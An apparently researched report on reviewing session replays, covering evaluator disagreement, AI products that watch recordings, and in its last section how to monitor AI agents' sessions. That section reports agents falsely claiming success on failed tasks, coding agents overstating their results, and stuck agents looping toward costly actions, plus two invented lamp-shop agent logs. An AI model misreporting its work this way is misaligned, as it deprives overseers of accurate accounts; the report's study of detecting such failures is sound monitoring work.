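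The largest group of evaluators to watch one recording had the lowest average rate of discovery. Capra (2006), in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, a dissertation at Virginia Tech, had 44 practitioners and graduate students watch ten minutes of somebody using the film database IMDb. On average they found 22% of all the problems and 34% of the severe ones. The average is low partly because nobody knows how many problems a website really has, so researchers measure each person against everything the group found. Every problem counted has at least one finder, so the average can't fall below 50% with two evaluators but can fall almost to 2% with 44. Capra's simulations confirmed that evaluators in a small group would have looked more thorough than they were.

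Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem. It was 37% among Capra's evaluators, close to the 42% among the four who had watched the tapes in 1998.

Of the recordings in this research, MeasuringU's silent videos are the most like session replay. The four reviewers agreed on 34% of the problems in them, compared with 41% when participants spoke, which the researchers consider weak evidence that speech improves agreement. In both sets of videos, almost half of the problems were each found by only one reviewer. The most experienced reviewer, who had watched thousands of sessions over ten years, found the most problems in both sets, about two-thirds each time. The least experienced wrote the most entries in both, but many were duplicates, suggestions or things that weren't problems.

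There don't seem to be similar results for session replay itself. People reviewing replays could easily agree with each other less, because they don't know what the visitor was trying to do.

### Whether two people found the same problem

Calculating agreement between two reviewers requires first deciding which entries on their lists describe the same problem. Suppose one reviewer of the lamp-shop session writes "Apply button doesn't respond" and another writes "customers can't use discount codes". The reviewers agree completely if these count as the same problem, and not at all if they count as different ones.

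Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) argue that such decisions largely determine the size of the effect. They had 50 beginners run usability tests and then match their problems with other people's, both alone and in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Overall agreement was roughly 40% whoever did the matching, but the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that there may be no correct matching, and that comparing lists is useful mainly because it helps people make sense of the problems. *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation* (2025) treats the lack of a single correct list as a basic feature of the field.

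Only one of the studies that Sauro reviewed gave a rule for deciding when two descriptions referred to the same problem. The work is also slow. Capra's three judges each spent over 50 hours reading and evaluating descriptions of problems from a ten-minute recording. For the United Airlines videos with speech, the researchers reduced 119 entries to 38 problems by merging similar ones and discarding 23 that were only suggestions or observations. If they had kept those 23, agreement would have been about 36% instead of 41%.

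The objection is a good reason to distrust small differences between studies, but it doesn't account for all the disagreement. Agreement can look too low if researchers match problems strictly, or too high if they match them generously. Some disagreements also concern a single moment, where there is little to match. In one United Airlines video, a participant choosing seats said, "Which one am I selecting for?", and then realised that the seat was for the other flight. Only two of the four reviewers recorded this as a problem. Matching is also unlikely to explain the ratings in the U-Haul study, unless the researchers often merged different problems.

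Reviewers' findings are easier to match when they come from replays, because every event in a recording has a time. If both reviewers of the lamp-shop session note 10.4 seconds, when the request failed, they clearly noticed the same event, even if they describe it differently. They can then discuss whether it is one problem or two, knowing that neither of them missed it.

### Written criteria and a second reviewer

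Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute much of the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague ideas of what counts as a problem. The MeasuringU reviewers, for example, were told only to record "issues and problems". One reviewer listed being puzzled about why the site recommended certain flights, although no participant had mentioned it. It was also unclear whether to count it as a problem when a participant looked for the cheapest first-class seat, since the task hadn't specified a class.

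A page of written criteria could settle most such questions beforehand. The lamp shop might count a problem only when a visitor visibly fails to do something or needs more than one attempt. Reviewers would list their own suggestions separately and give a time for every entry. The shop could call a problem critical if it stops a purchase, serious if the visitor has to work around it, and minor if it costs only a few seconds. Two reviewers might still differ about whether a pause was a failed attempt, but they would be rating events by the same standards.

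Criteria probably help more with comparing evaluators' lists of problems than with finding problems. Capra drew up ten guidelines for describing problems, such as avoiding jargon and including evidence, and had judges grade the evaluators' reports on six of them. Evaluators whose reports followed the guidelines more closely didn't find more of the problems. Userfocus suggests that people who have to review alone should keep a detailed log of what the user did, so that the most dramatic moments don't distract them from the rest. A replay tool's event stream already provides much of that log.

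Adding a second reviewer does turn up more problems, and the agreement figures give an idea of how many. If two people each find the same number of problems and their agreement is a, the second person increases the total by:

(1 − a) ÷ (1 + a)

Capra's evaluators agreed on 50% of severe problems. For that level of agreement, the formula predicts an increase of 33%, and Capra's simulation gave 34%. The table applies the formula to all problems, severe or not.

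| Study | Reviewers | What they watched | Agreement between two reviewers | Extra problems from a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and colleagues | 4 | Four test sessions | 42% | 41% |
| Capra | 44 | One ten-minute session | 37% | 46% |
| Hertzum and colleagues | 19, in two groups | Five sessions per group | About 30% | 54% |
| Sauro and colleagues, with speech | 4 | 16 videos | 41% | 42% |
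| Sauro and colleagues, silent | 4 | 24 videos | 34% | 49% |

Adding a second reviewer to watch silent recordings would therefore increase the number of problems found by about half and double the staff time. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* says that commercial projects commonly have one researcher because they need quick decisions, and recommends adding more when the stakes are higher.

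However, the second person is more likely to find new problems by watching different recordings. Suppose a problem affects 5% of sessions and each reviewer recognises it half the time. One person watching 12 random recordings has a 26% chance of finding it. Adding a second person raises the chance to 37% if they watch the same 12, assuming the two reviewers overlook problems independently, and to 46% if they watch 12 different ones.

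But two people who never watch the same recording can't discover that they have different standards. A sensible compromise is for both to review a few of the same recordings separately, compare their lists, revise the criteria wherever they disagree, and then divide up the rest.

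## Handing the watching to a model

Dividing recordings between two people only doubles what a team can watch, so replay vendors now sell AI models that review recordings and report what they find. The products differ mainly in the model's input, which may be counts of actions, a list of events or a video of the screen.

### What the products read

According to LogRocket's manuals, Galileo AI gives a severity score to problems that the company's ordinary software has already detected, such as errors, rage clicks and dead clicks. This is more limited than "watching every session", which is how LogRocket's chief executive said Galileo worked when the company announced it in December 2023. LogRocket's *Signal Severity* defines the score as how likely a problem is to frustrate users or stop them from finishing a task. The score covers roughly the last 30 days, and if it passes a threshold, LogRocket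 opens a high-priority issue for the customer's staff.

The model that calculates the severity score uses only counts of actions, according to LogRocket's *Galileo AI*. A language model reads session events and writes plain titles, changing "Dead click on Submit button" to "Users unable to verify phone numbers during sign-up process". Other features summarise up to ten sessions by one user, or a sample of sessions in which people dropped out of a funnel. A shopper who misreads a delivery charge and leaves might appear in that sample, but would probably not affect any severity score, because the ordinary software has nothing to detect.

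PostHog offers four automated reviewers. Three read only events, so they can report what people did but not what the screen showed, as PostHog's *Getting a robot to watch for you* explains. The fourth, Replay Vision, turns the recording into a video, sends it to Google's Gemini model and usually gets a result within a couple of minutes, according to PostHog's *Getting started with Replay Vision*. The model also uses the session's events.

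A customer sets up Replay Vision by creating a scanner, which consists of a question, filters and a type of answer (yes or no, a category, a score or a written summary). PostHog then uses a model to answer the question for every session that matches the filters, and stores each answer with the model's reasons, its confidence and links to the moments it relied on.

According to PostHog's *Creating scanners*, a new scanner by default covers only the most active 65% or so of matching sessions, and it always skips recordings with more than an hour of activity. PostHog tells customers to include all recordings if they are looking for quiet behaviour, such as people giving up. If a customer overlooks that setting, the scanner may skip the sessions that frustration signals also miss.

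Datadog has a feature in preview that starts from a funnel. According to Datadog's *Usability Issue Detection*, the feature analyses the replays and events of every matching session, including those of people who completed the funnel, since a person can run into trouble and still buy. It could therefore find the lamp-shop customers who entered a discount code but paid full price without noticing.

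Fullstory lets a customer's own AI assistant query its data. In the sample conversation in Fullstory's *Find where users are struggling*, the assistant ranks problems by the number of users affected, then reads the events of a few sessions. It reports that 1,617 people rage-clicked on a button for applying a promo code. After reviewing four sessions, it explains that the page displays a message saying the code has worked, but the total stays the same. Four sessions are enough to discover such a fault, but not to show that it caused all 1,617 cases. Even if the assistant had picked the four at random and all of them showed the fault, the fault might account for as few as 47% of the cases, at a 95% confidence level.

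| Product | What the model reads | Which sessions |
|---|---|---|
| LogRocket's severity score | Counts of actions | Those with a detected problem |
| PostHog's session summary | Events | One session, or a batch the customer asks about |
| PostHog's Replay Vision | Video and events | Those that match a scanner's filters, minus exclusions |
| Datadog's usability detection | Replays and events | All those that match a funnel |
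| Fullstory's assistant interface | Counts of signals, then events | A few for each problem |

Video helps most with failures that the events don't record. If the lamp shop's page accepts a discount code but never applies it, a list of clicks and page views looks like an ordinary checkout, while a video shows the unchanged total. But video can miss quick actions. Gemini takes one frame per second by default, as Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) note in *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*. At that rate, the shopper's last three clicks on "Apply" would fall within one or two frames, and a menu that opened and immediately closed might not appear at all. A model that also has the events can still see the clicks.

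### From a rage click to a draft fix

The fullest public account of what happens after a model finds something comes from PostHog, which tried Replay Vision on people using its own product. Its scanner decided whether each person had done what they came to do, and labelled the session "success" or "struggled". In two weeks it read about 3,400 sessions and raised about 1,850 signals, each a report of one struggle. The signals then went through four steps:

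1. Software groups related signals into a report.
2. When a report has gathered enough weight, it goes to a research agent, an AI program that looks for the cause in PostHog's code and data.
3. If the agent decides that the problem is worth acting on, it writes a fix and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.
4. An employee reviews the draft and decides whether to merge it into the product.

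The bug that made the filter menu close as soon as it opened went through the first three steps on 1 July. One person rage-clicked on the menu at 11:30 and another at 11:47. The scanner flagged both sessions, and the software grouped the two signals and passed them to the research agent a little after noon. The agent found the cause within a few minutes and opened a draft fix at 12:53, 83 minutes after the first rage click.

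Two sessions were enough to start this process. LogRocket requires a problem to occur at least three times before Galileo can treat it as severe, so Galileo might not have rated this one severe until another user had it. A higher minimum keeps staff from investigating coincidences but delays the discovery of real faults, especially on pages with few visitors.

The pipeline was slower to catch the menu that ignored people's first click. The agent went from research to a draft in only about 30 minutes, and it noticed the same struggle in two parts of the product, so it fixed the code they shared. But the fault dated from 23 June, and the draft has a higher number than the one from 1 July, so the fault was at least eight days old by the time of the draft. When detection takes a week, the speed of the later steps matters less to customers.

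In the case of the property hidden under the next tab, the agent itself checked the recording against PostHog's usage data and found that the problem affected thousands of other people. It took less than three hours to get from detection to the merged fix.

No employee took part in any of these cases until there was a draft to review. When PostHog wrote about them, its staff had merged one of the three fixes but not yet the other two. PostHog later described two more fixes that its staff had merged, one for the text that looked like a button and one for the search that wrongly found nothing. It hasn't published how many drafts its staff rejected, or how many of the 1,850 signals led to a fix. It could probably publish these numbers, because it shows customers how many reports and pull requests each scanner's signals have contributed to.

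### When half the sessions are flagged

The scanner raised about 54 signals per 100 sessions. PostHog called it an open question whether half was the right share and promised to return to it, but did not do so in the post.

If such a scanner flags 54% of sessions and only 20% contain a real struggle, at most 37% of its flags can be correct (20 ÷ 54), even if it catches every struggle. Contentsquare, using a broad definition, found some sign of frustration in 35% of sessions. If the same share of PostHog's sessions contained a struggle, at least a third of the flags would be wrong. The true share may also be as high as half, since PostHog is complicated software and setting up a feature in it can take several attempts. The flags could then be accurate but still not help much in choosing what to watch, because any given fault can be at most about 1.85 times as common among flagged sessions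 as among all sessions (100 ÷ 54).

However, each signal includes a description of what went wrong, so software can group the signals, which is hard to do with bare scores. PostHog's current manual also describes a stricter approach, in which any scanner can now look for product faults alongside its main question, but most scans are meant to report none. A finding must be concrete enough for someone who knows nothing about the session to act on it.

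### How much the models watch, and at what price

PostHog says Replay Vision watched 1,291,000 recordings in the three weeks after its launch. At the rate in PostHog's viewing study, people would have opened roughly 980,000 web recordings in that time, so the model probably covered more recordings than all of PostHog's human viewers, and far more of each one. But PostHog's customers make about 580 million web recordings in three weeks. The model watched only about one in 450, so even with its help, nearly all recordings still go unwatched.

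Price is one likely reason. PostHog's *Quota and limits* lists a price of two, five or 15 cents per recording of any length, depending on the model. The default model costs five cents, at least ten times what PostHog charges to make a web recording. A site with a million recordings a month would pay about $1,700 to make them and $50,000 to have the default model watch them all. The median company, with 340 recordings a quarter, would pay $17 a quarter to have them all watched, before any free credits.

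The model is still far cheaper than a person. Someone paid $30 an hour costs $2.50 for each five-minute recording they watch at normal speed, which is 50 times the default price. Filters lower the cost further. The lamp shop could pay $200 a month for the model to watch all 4,000 attempts to use a discount code.

A budget that runs out can distort the results. A scanner that reaches its limit stops until the next billing period, and PostHog doesn't automatically go back to the sessions it skipped. Anyone counting the scanner's "yes" answers each week would see the problem seemingly disappear near the end of the month and return at the beginning of the next. A lower random sampling rate avoids this by spreading the scans over the whole period, but the analyst then has to scale up the count to estimate the total.

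### Tests on recordings of people

Vendors don't seem to have published precision or recall for any of these products. LogRocket's launch announcement relied on examples from customers such as the boot retailer Tecovas, where Galileo found dead clicks on the "Shop Now" and "Checkout" buttons. LogRocket said the fault could have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even if that estimate is right, the example doesn't show how many other reports Tecovas had to read.

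The most relevant independent test is small. In 2026, four MeasuringU researchers watched a six-minute video of someone trying to book a table at a Denver sushi restaurant on the website OpenTable. MeasuringU gave the same video and instructions to ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, and ran each model four times. The result is especially useful here because Gemini 3 Flash is also the default model in Replay Vision.

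The four researchers found nine problems. ChatGPT found five of them and Gemini four, counting any problem a model found in at least one of its four runs. One ChatGPT run found none of the nine. Reviewers often disagree, so no model could be expected to match everyone's list, but these researchers agreed with one another unusually well, at 66% on average. Their average agreement was 36% with Gemini and only 19% with ChatGPT.

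The models also reported 11 problems that no researcher had listed. Ray and Scott's *AI Found One Real Bug* summarises MeasuringU's follow-up, which checked all 11 against the video. One was real. Gemini had flagged the participant's use of the browser's own search function to look for "sushi" on a page that didn't list it. Seven were false alarms, and three described things that never happened. For example, Gemini reported that the participant had chosen the highest price tier, when she had chosen a middle one.

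With the browser search added, the list has ten known problems, and each model found five. ChatGPT made 12 different reports, for a precision of 42%, and Gemini made nine, for a precision of 56%. These percentages are very rough because they come from one video. The senior researcher who decided which of the human findings were real had also contributed to the list. Newer models may well do better.

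Running a model several times helps remove invented events, because two of the three came from a single Gemini run. It doesn't remove a misunderstanding that recurs across runs. In three of its four runs, ChatGPT decided that the participant had failed because the restaurant's label said "seafood" rather than "sushi". Session replay offers a better check on invented events than a video alone, because the event stream records what the visitor clicked. In this test, a model reported that someone chose 5:10 when they had clicked 5:00. With an event stream, software could reject such a claim without anyone watching the recording.

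Two other studies had software engineers judge models' reports, with better results. Lubos and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash recordings of 16 websites where customers design products such as ties, guitars and bicycles. The model checked each recording against 18 written criteria, one at a time, and reported 148 problems. Three reviewers assessed each report, and at least two of them considered it plausible in 88.5% of cases. All three agreed in only 54% of cases.

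A problem the model reports can be plausible without having hindered anyone. One of the researchers had made the recordings to demonstrate the websites, so there were no visitors who could get stuck. The model often reported missing features, such as a way to save and compare several designs. It also overlooked a save button because the button had an icon and no text. The researchers didn't measure how many problems the model missed.

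The other study, *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026), had 95 engineers and advanced students watch a recording of someone doing a task and then rate the three problems that a model had ranked as most serious. On average, they rated the problems 4.04 out of 5 for plausibility. In a third of the 285 ratings, the participant said they wouldn't have noticed the problem on their own. These ratings may be too favorable to the model, because participants saw only its top three reports and read each one before judging it. One participant objected that the model had reported missing error messages as a problem, although the person in the recording had entered a correct code and never caused an error.

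| Test | Model | Reports that held up | Known problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeasuringU, one six-minute video | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| MeasuringU, the same video | Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 5 of 9 | 5 of 10 |
| Lubos and colleagues, 16 product-design websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131 of 148, judged plausible | Not measured |

Models that read what people say have scored higher, but session replay doesn't record speech. Kuang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing the Evaluation of Usability Test Results*, cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 analysed transcripts of usability tests with 86% precision and 71% recall. Kuang and colleagues also had experts rate findings from people, from models, and from models with a person reviewing the output. The reviewed findings received the highest ratings, especially when the researchers had told the model to act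 as an expert evaluator.

These tests all differ from what Replay Vision usually does. The researchers mostly asked the models to find problems in general or check broad criteria, while a scanner can check something as narrow as whether the visitor clicked "Apply" and saw the total stay the same. A narrow question should be easier to answer correctly because it leaves less room for interpretation. Checking whether someone "struggled" is closer to the open-ended task that the models did poorly on.

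### Checking a scanner

PostHog warns customers that when a session is ambiguous, the model's default is to "make something up", and recommends including instructions in the question for when there isn't enough evidence. Telling the model to answer "no" in those cases reduces false alarms but groups the unclear sessions with those that had no problem. PostHog's yes-or-no scanners also have an "inconclusive" option, which keeps the unclear sessions separate so that a person can look at a few.

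The company advises trying a new scanner on five to ten recordings that the customer already understands. This should expose a badly worded question, but it can't establish how accurate the scanner is. A scanner that gets all ten right could still have an error rate of up to 26%, and recordings that a person understands well are likely to be the easier ones.

Customers can rate each answer with a thumbs up or down and add a note. PostHog's *Improving scanners with ratings* explains that the software turns these ratings into short rules for later scans. The totals could also measure accuracy, but only if staff rate random samples of "yes" and "no" answers, as they would to check a frustration signal. Otherwise, people are more likely to rate answers that annoy them. The samples should come from sessions scanned after the latest rules took effect, because a scanner ought to do well on the examples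 used to make its rules.

Each answer can have only one rating, and a later rating replaces an earlier one. If two colleagues disagree, the scanner learns from the later rating and no record of the disagreement remains, so a team should agree on its criteria before it starts rating.

### The findings pile up

PostHog acknowledges that an AI summary still leaves customers with a to-do list, which it calls "a smaller, better-organised pile of things nobody has time to do". The list can still be long. Suppose 2% of a site's 100,000 sessions contain a serious problem, and a scanner catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It produces 6,700 findings, of which 1,800 are real. If a person takes two minutes to open each recording at the right moment and decide whether the finding is real, checking them all takes 223 hours. At $30 an hour, this costs $6,700, compared with $5,000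 for the scanning.

Grouping makes the job manageable. If the 6,700 findings fall into 60 groups, someone could check five from each in ten hours. But the software then has to decide which findings describe the same problem, and human experts disagree about that. Grouping can also make a model's mistakes look convincing, because a model that misreads one button will probably misread it in hundreds of sessions, and those identical errors form a large group. A reviewer should therefore look at the evidence in a large group before taking its size as a sign that the problem is real.

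Vendors also limit how much they show. Galileo highlights the five to 25 problems it ranks as most important, even when an application has thousands, and LogRocket's weekly digest lists only five. A team can get through such a list, but a problem that ranks 26th may go unseen, as it would in a recording nobody opened. When staff ignore a problem or lower its priority, Galileo ranks similar ones lower afterwards. This saves time if the staff were right, but if they dismissed a real fault because it seemed trivial, they may not be shown the next one like it.

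When an agent drafts fixes automatically, developers have fewer problems to investigate but more code to review. Reviewing a fix can be harder than watching a short clip, because the reviewer has to judge whether the model understood the session, whether the agent found the right cause, and whether the change will break something else. The replay may also be deleted before the review. Datadog keeps detected issues for 15 months but normally deletes replays after 30 days, so a developer who reaches an issue in the second month can read the model's description but may not be able to watch what the visitor did.

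## How agent sessions differ from visitors' sessions

Someone watching a visitor's session has to guess what the visitor wanted. With an AI agent, the reviewer can usually look it up, because somebody gave the agent its task in writing. The agent also writes about its steps as it goes, and its developers can often run it again on the same task. These differences help, but reviewers still have to choose which sessions to open.

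### A written task and an unreliable account

An agent's session has a written task, so a reviewer can check the result directly. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested agents on seven websites and scored each run by what had changed in the site's stored data. If the task was to mark five unread invoice emails as read, a run passed only if all five had changed and no other message had.

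Many tasks don't have such a definite result. It is easier to check whether an agent ordered the right lamp than whether it recommended a good one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that several different answers to a request may be acceptable, depending on who is asking.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. It failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those. It never used its command for declaring failure. Overall, 81% of its success claims were correct, but this fell from 88% for runs of ten steps or fewer to 41% for runs of more than 50 steps.

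What the agent wrote during a run was more useful. In 83% of failed runs, it wrote at least once that something wasn't working or that it should try another approach, compared with 45% of successful runs, though failed runs were also longer and so gave it more chances to. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported that it was done.

### Running the task again

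Researchers can ask an agent what else it might have clicked, which nobody can ask a visitor. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a due date in January 2030 and got lost in the calendar. At each step, the researchers asked the model ten times what it would do next. The agent was close to guessing when it clicked a day and so closed the calendar, since the ten answers at that step named seven different parts of the page, none more than twice.

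Repeating a whole run helps show whether a failure is recurrent or a one-off. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, even though nothing has changed. A few successful repeats therefore don't prove that the failure was a one-off.

For a fair comparison, a repeated run also has to start from the same conditions as the original. Yin and colleagues reset the website's data, the browser and the agent's conversation before every run. That is easy on a test site, but an agent that has already emailed a customer or paid for a lamp can't return to the same starting point.

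### What a stuck agent does

A stuck visitor usually leaves, while a stuck agent may carry on until something stops it. After closing the calendar, Pan and colleagues' agent cycled among the same three elements for 14 steps, cancelled the form and started again. The run ended only when it reached its limit of 30 steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that kept saying it was giving up and was still doing so at turn 71.

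An agent's persistence costs money. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the average failed task cost 31 cents, compared with about nine cents for the average solved task. The larger danger is what the agent does while it is stuck. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) argues that loops become a problem when each pass can reach a costly operation and no effective limit applies. An agent stuck on a delivery form wastes a little money, but one that keeps returning to "Place order" might make another purchase each time.

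More capable agents seem to get stuck less visibly. Kumar and colleagues gave the same tasks to a smaller agent, which solved 113 of the 361, reached the limit of 100 steps in 147 runs and declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent solved 290, and only six of its failures reached the limit, so its failures were harder to tell from its successes.

### Common friction and rare acts

A website team mostly wants to find problems that affect many visitors. A fault that affects one visitor in 10,000 may not be worth a day's work to fix. Someone reviewing an agent's sessions also cares about common failures, but one session in 10,000 could matter more than all the others if the agent deleted a customer's records. At that rate, a reviewer picking sessions at random would need to open about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one case.

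In *Q*, a short guide to choosing which of an AI system's records to review, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend finding rare failures by searching for features that tend to accompany them, such as retries or a particular sequence of tool calls. They also advise including some random records in every batch.

Checking whether the agent completed its task won't reveal everything it did. One part of Kumar and colleagues' system was only supposed to inspect the computer before work began, but in a run that received full marks, it left a temporary file on the desktop and an application open. That did no harm, but an agent could do something much worse and still finish its task. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists permissions among the things a log can record, along with each operation's inputs and results and the agent's stated reasons.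 With permissions in the log, a reviewer can search for attempts to exceed them, though this wouldn't catch an agent that was allowed to issue refunds and sent one to the wrong customer.

### Translating the frustration signals

The signals used to rank visitors' sessions have fairly natural equivalents in agents' sessions, but their timing rules don't work there. Datadog's *Frustration signals* defines rage clicks as repeated clicks within one second. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a single call to the model typically took almost seven seconds, so that agent could never have clicked fast enough. Rules for agents have to be based on the number of steps instead of elapsed time.

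| Visitor's signal | Agent's counterpart | Possible harmless explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rage click | The same action repeated | The agent is doing the same job on many items | Tested alone as a predictor of failure |
| Dead click | An action that changes nothing | The page is slow to respond | A proposal; tested only in combination with other signals |
| Error click | An action followed by an error | The agent tries something, learns from the error and recovers | A proposal; tested only in combination with other signals |
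| U-turn | A return to an earlier state | The agent is backing out of a dead end | Tested alone as a predictor of failure |

Researchers disagree about what counts as a repeated action, much as vendors disagree about what counts as a rage click. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counts three or more consecutive calls to the same tool with exactly the same arguments, and found this in 12.4% of one model's runs. Its example is an agent that entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If each command took the agent further north, it was making progress. *DeLoop* (2026) avoids such false alarms by counting a repeated call only if it also returns the same result. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) instead requires the agent to be in the same situation each time.

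Exact matching also misses repeats that differ slightly. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, includes an agent that sent six queries in a row with only minor changes in wording. *CANDID* (2026) treats clicks that land close together as the same action, then has a model check whether the agent is really in a loop. Kumar and colleagues tried a rule based on recurring sequences of three actions in long runs. Its results matched people's judgement on 12 of 15 runs, but it wrongly flagged agents that were formatting table cells one at a time and missed agents that kept switching between approaches that all failed.

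*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an agent as stuck if its state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. Reading a page or checking a file doesn't change anything even when the agent isn't stuck, so a sensible version of this rule would count only actions meant to change something.

An agent's log can show more clearly than a visitor's which action led to an error. Session replay tools use timing to connect a visitor's click with an error (an "error click"), whereas an agent's tool call often returns its own error. The reviewer still needs to know whether the agent was at fault. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) puts outages and rate limits in a separate category because they reveal little about the agent's decisions.

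**Returns to an earlier state.** *AgentLens* (2026) looks for coding agents that fall back to an earlier stage of their work. It gives an orderly run a coherence score of 1, while a run with three such returns and a cluster of blind retries scores about 0.51. But going back is sometimes right. When Yin and colleagues altered websites so that agents had to abandon a blocked path and try another, the six main agents' pass rates fell by 26 to 38 percentage points. A reviewer who treated every return as a fault would penalise something these agents needed to do more often.

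Kumar and colleagues tested some of these signals individually, scoring each on how well it separated failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller agent, returning to earlier screens scored 0.77 and repeating actions scored 0.75. For the stronger agent, neither was among the best signals, and the amount of text it produced scored higher, at 0.80. Signals modelled on frustration may therefore become less useful as agents improve.

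Pendo's *Rage prompts are the new rage clicks* looks for the equivalent of rage clicks in what people type to agents. Pendo sells software that detects "rage prompts", in which someone repeats a request, types in capitals, swears or asks for a human. Its counterpart to a dead click is a request that the agent can't handle. Pendo reports no test of these signals, and they can't help when an agent works alone. When a person takes part, it seems worth watching both the person and the agent. *TRACER* (2026) predicts failures from signs of uncertainty in both, and lost most of its advantage over other methods when the researchers removed either the user's signs or the agent's.

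### Two agents at the lamp shop

In the first invented log, an agent has to buy an $80 lamp with the discount code LAMP10, which takes 10% off. The difficulty in the log is based on a real run that Pan and colleagues describe, in which an agent typed "Seattle, WA" into a box that already contained "Columbus, OH" and searched for both.

| Step | Action | Result | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the checkout page | The discount box already contains WELCOME | None |
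| 2 | Type LAMP10 in the box | The box contains WELCOMELAMP10 | None |
| 3 | Click "Apply" | Error: unknown code | Error |
| 4 | Type LAMP10 in the box | The error clears; the text gets longer | None |
| 5 | Click "Apply" | Error: unknown code | Error |
| 6 | Type LAMP10 in the box | The error clears; the text gets longer | Repeated action |
| 7 | Click "Apply" | Error: unknown code | Error and repeated action |
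| 8 | Report that the code doesn't work | The run ends | None |

Two signals fire if the rule for repeated actions is three identical actions anywhere in the run. A rule that required three in a row would miss them, because the agent alternates between typing and clicking. The other two signals don't fire, because every action changes the page and the text keeps growing, so the page never returns to an earlier state. A reviewer who opened this session would see the cause at step 2, and would also see that the agent's explanation was wrong, because it never tried the code by itself.

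A second agent gets the same task, but the box is empty and the shop's page accepts a code without applying it, as in the silent failure described earlier.

| Step | Action | Result | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the checkout page | The total is $80 and the discount box is empty | None |
| 2 | Type LAMP10 in the box | The box contains LAMP10 | None |
| 3 | Click "Apply" | "Code applied" appears; the total stays at $80 | None |
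| 4 | Click "Place order" | An order confirmation appears | None |
| 5 | Report that it bought the lamp with 10% off | The run ends | None |

The task was to get the discount, but the shop charged $80 instead of $72. The agent repeats nothing, meets no errors, and finishes in fewer steps than the first one, so a ranking by such signals would put the session at the bottom of the list. Comparing the order with the written task would reveal the missed discount at once.

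Yin and colleagues found that in 75% of the six main agents' failures on the altered websites, the agent had declared the run finished although a required change was missing. One type of alteration made the site return a success response without saving anything, and agents failed 70% of those runs. Across the altered sites in general, people's pass rate on the first attempt fell by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9 for the agents. An agent may therefore fail on a page that causes visitors little trouble.

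Coding agents make similar mistakes. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong branch. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the false claims in that study. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

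An agent's failure to check its work might be a useful signal. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test in which agents edit 3D scenes, contrasts two runs. One hit 12 tool errors and continued to the 80-step limit. The other stopped by itself after eight steps; it made six edits, never looked at the resulting scene, and got every direction wrong. A reviewer could search for runs in which the agent reports success without inspecting its work, but this is only a proposal. The search might miss the second lamp-shop agent, since the unchanged total was on the page in front of it.

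### Cheap signals compared with random choice

Only one experiment seems to have directly compared signals with random choice for picking agent sessions to review. Chen and colleagues used recorded runs from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve airline and shop customers played by a language model. They picked 100 runs at random, 100 with at least ten messages from the customer, and 100 by a combination of signals, including loops, failed actions, rephrased requests and expressions of thanks. Simple rules detected all of these signals without calling a model. Three experts, who did not know how the researchers had picked each run, then judged whether it would give a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent.

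| How the researchers picked the runs | Informative runs | Failed runs | Informative share of failed runs | Informative share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54 of 100 | 37 | 76% | 41% |
| By length | 74 of 100 | 70 | 84% | 50% |
| By signals | 82 of 100 | 52 | 96% | 67% |

Choosing runs by the signals clearly beat choosing them at random. A reviewer would need to read 1.2 runs for each informative one, instead of almost 1.9. The signals' lead over choosing by length was small enough to be due to chance. That lead grows if both samples are adjusted to contain the same share of failures as the random sample, with 78% of the runs chosen by signals being informative, against 63% of those chosen by length.

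Selecting runs by length was better for finding failures alone, turning up 70 failed runs compared with 52 for signals. Signals were more useful for finding successful runs with problems, such as a broken policy or wasteful use of tools. Plano's *Signals*, the manual for a tool that adds these signals to agents' records, presents them as a way to avoid having a model judge every session.

The experts often disagreed about which runs were informative. One judged 57% of them informative and another 74%. Chen and colleagues tested the signals only as a group, so the result doesn't show which signals, such as loops or complaints, contributed most. They acknowledge that the method won't pick out runs that are wrong but fluent and unremarkable.

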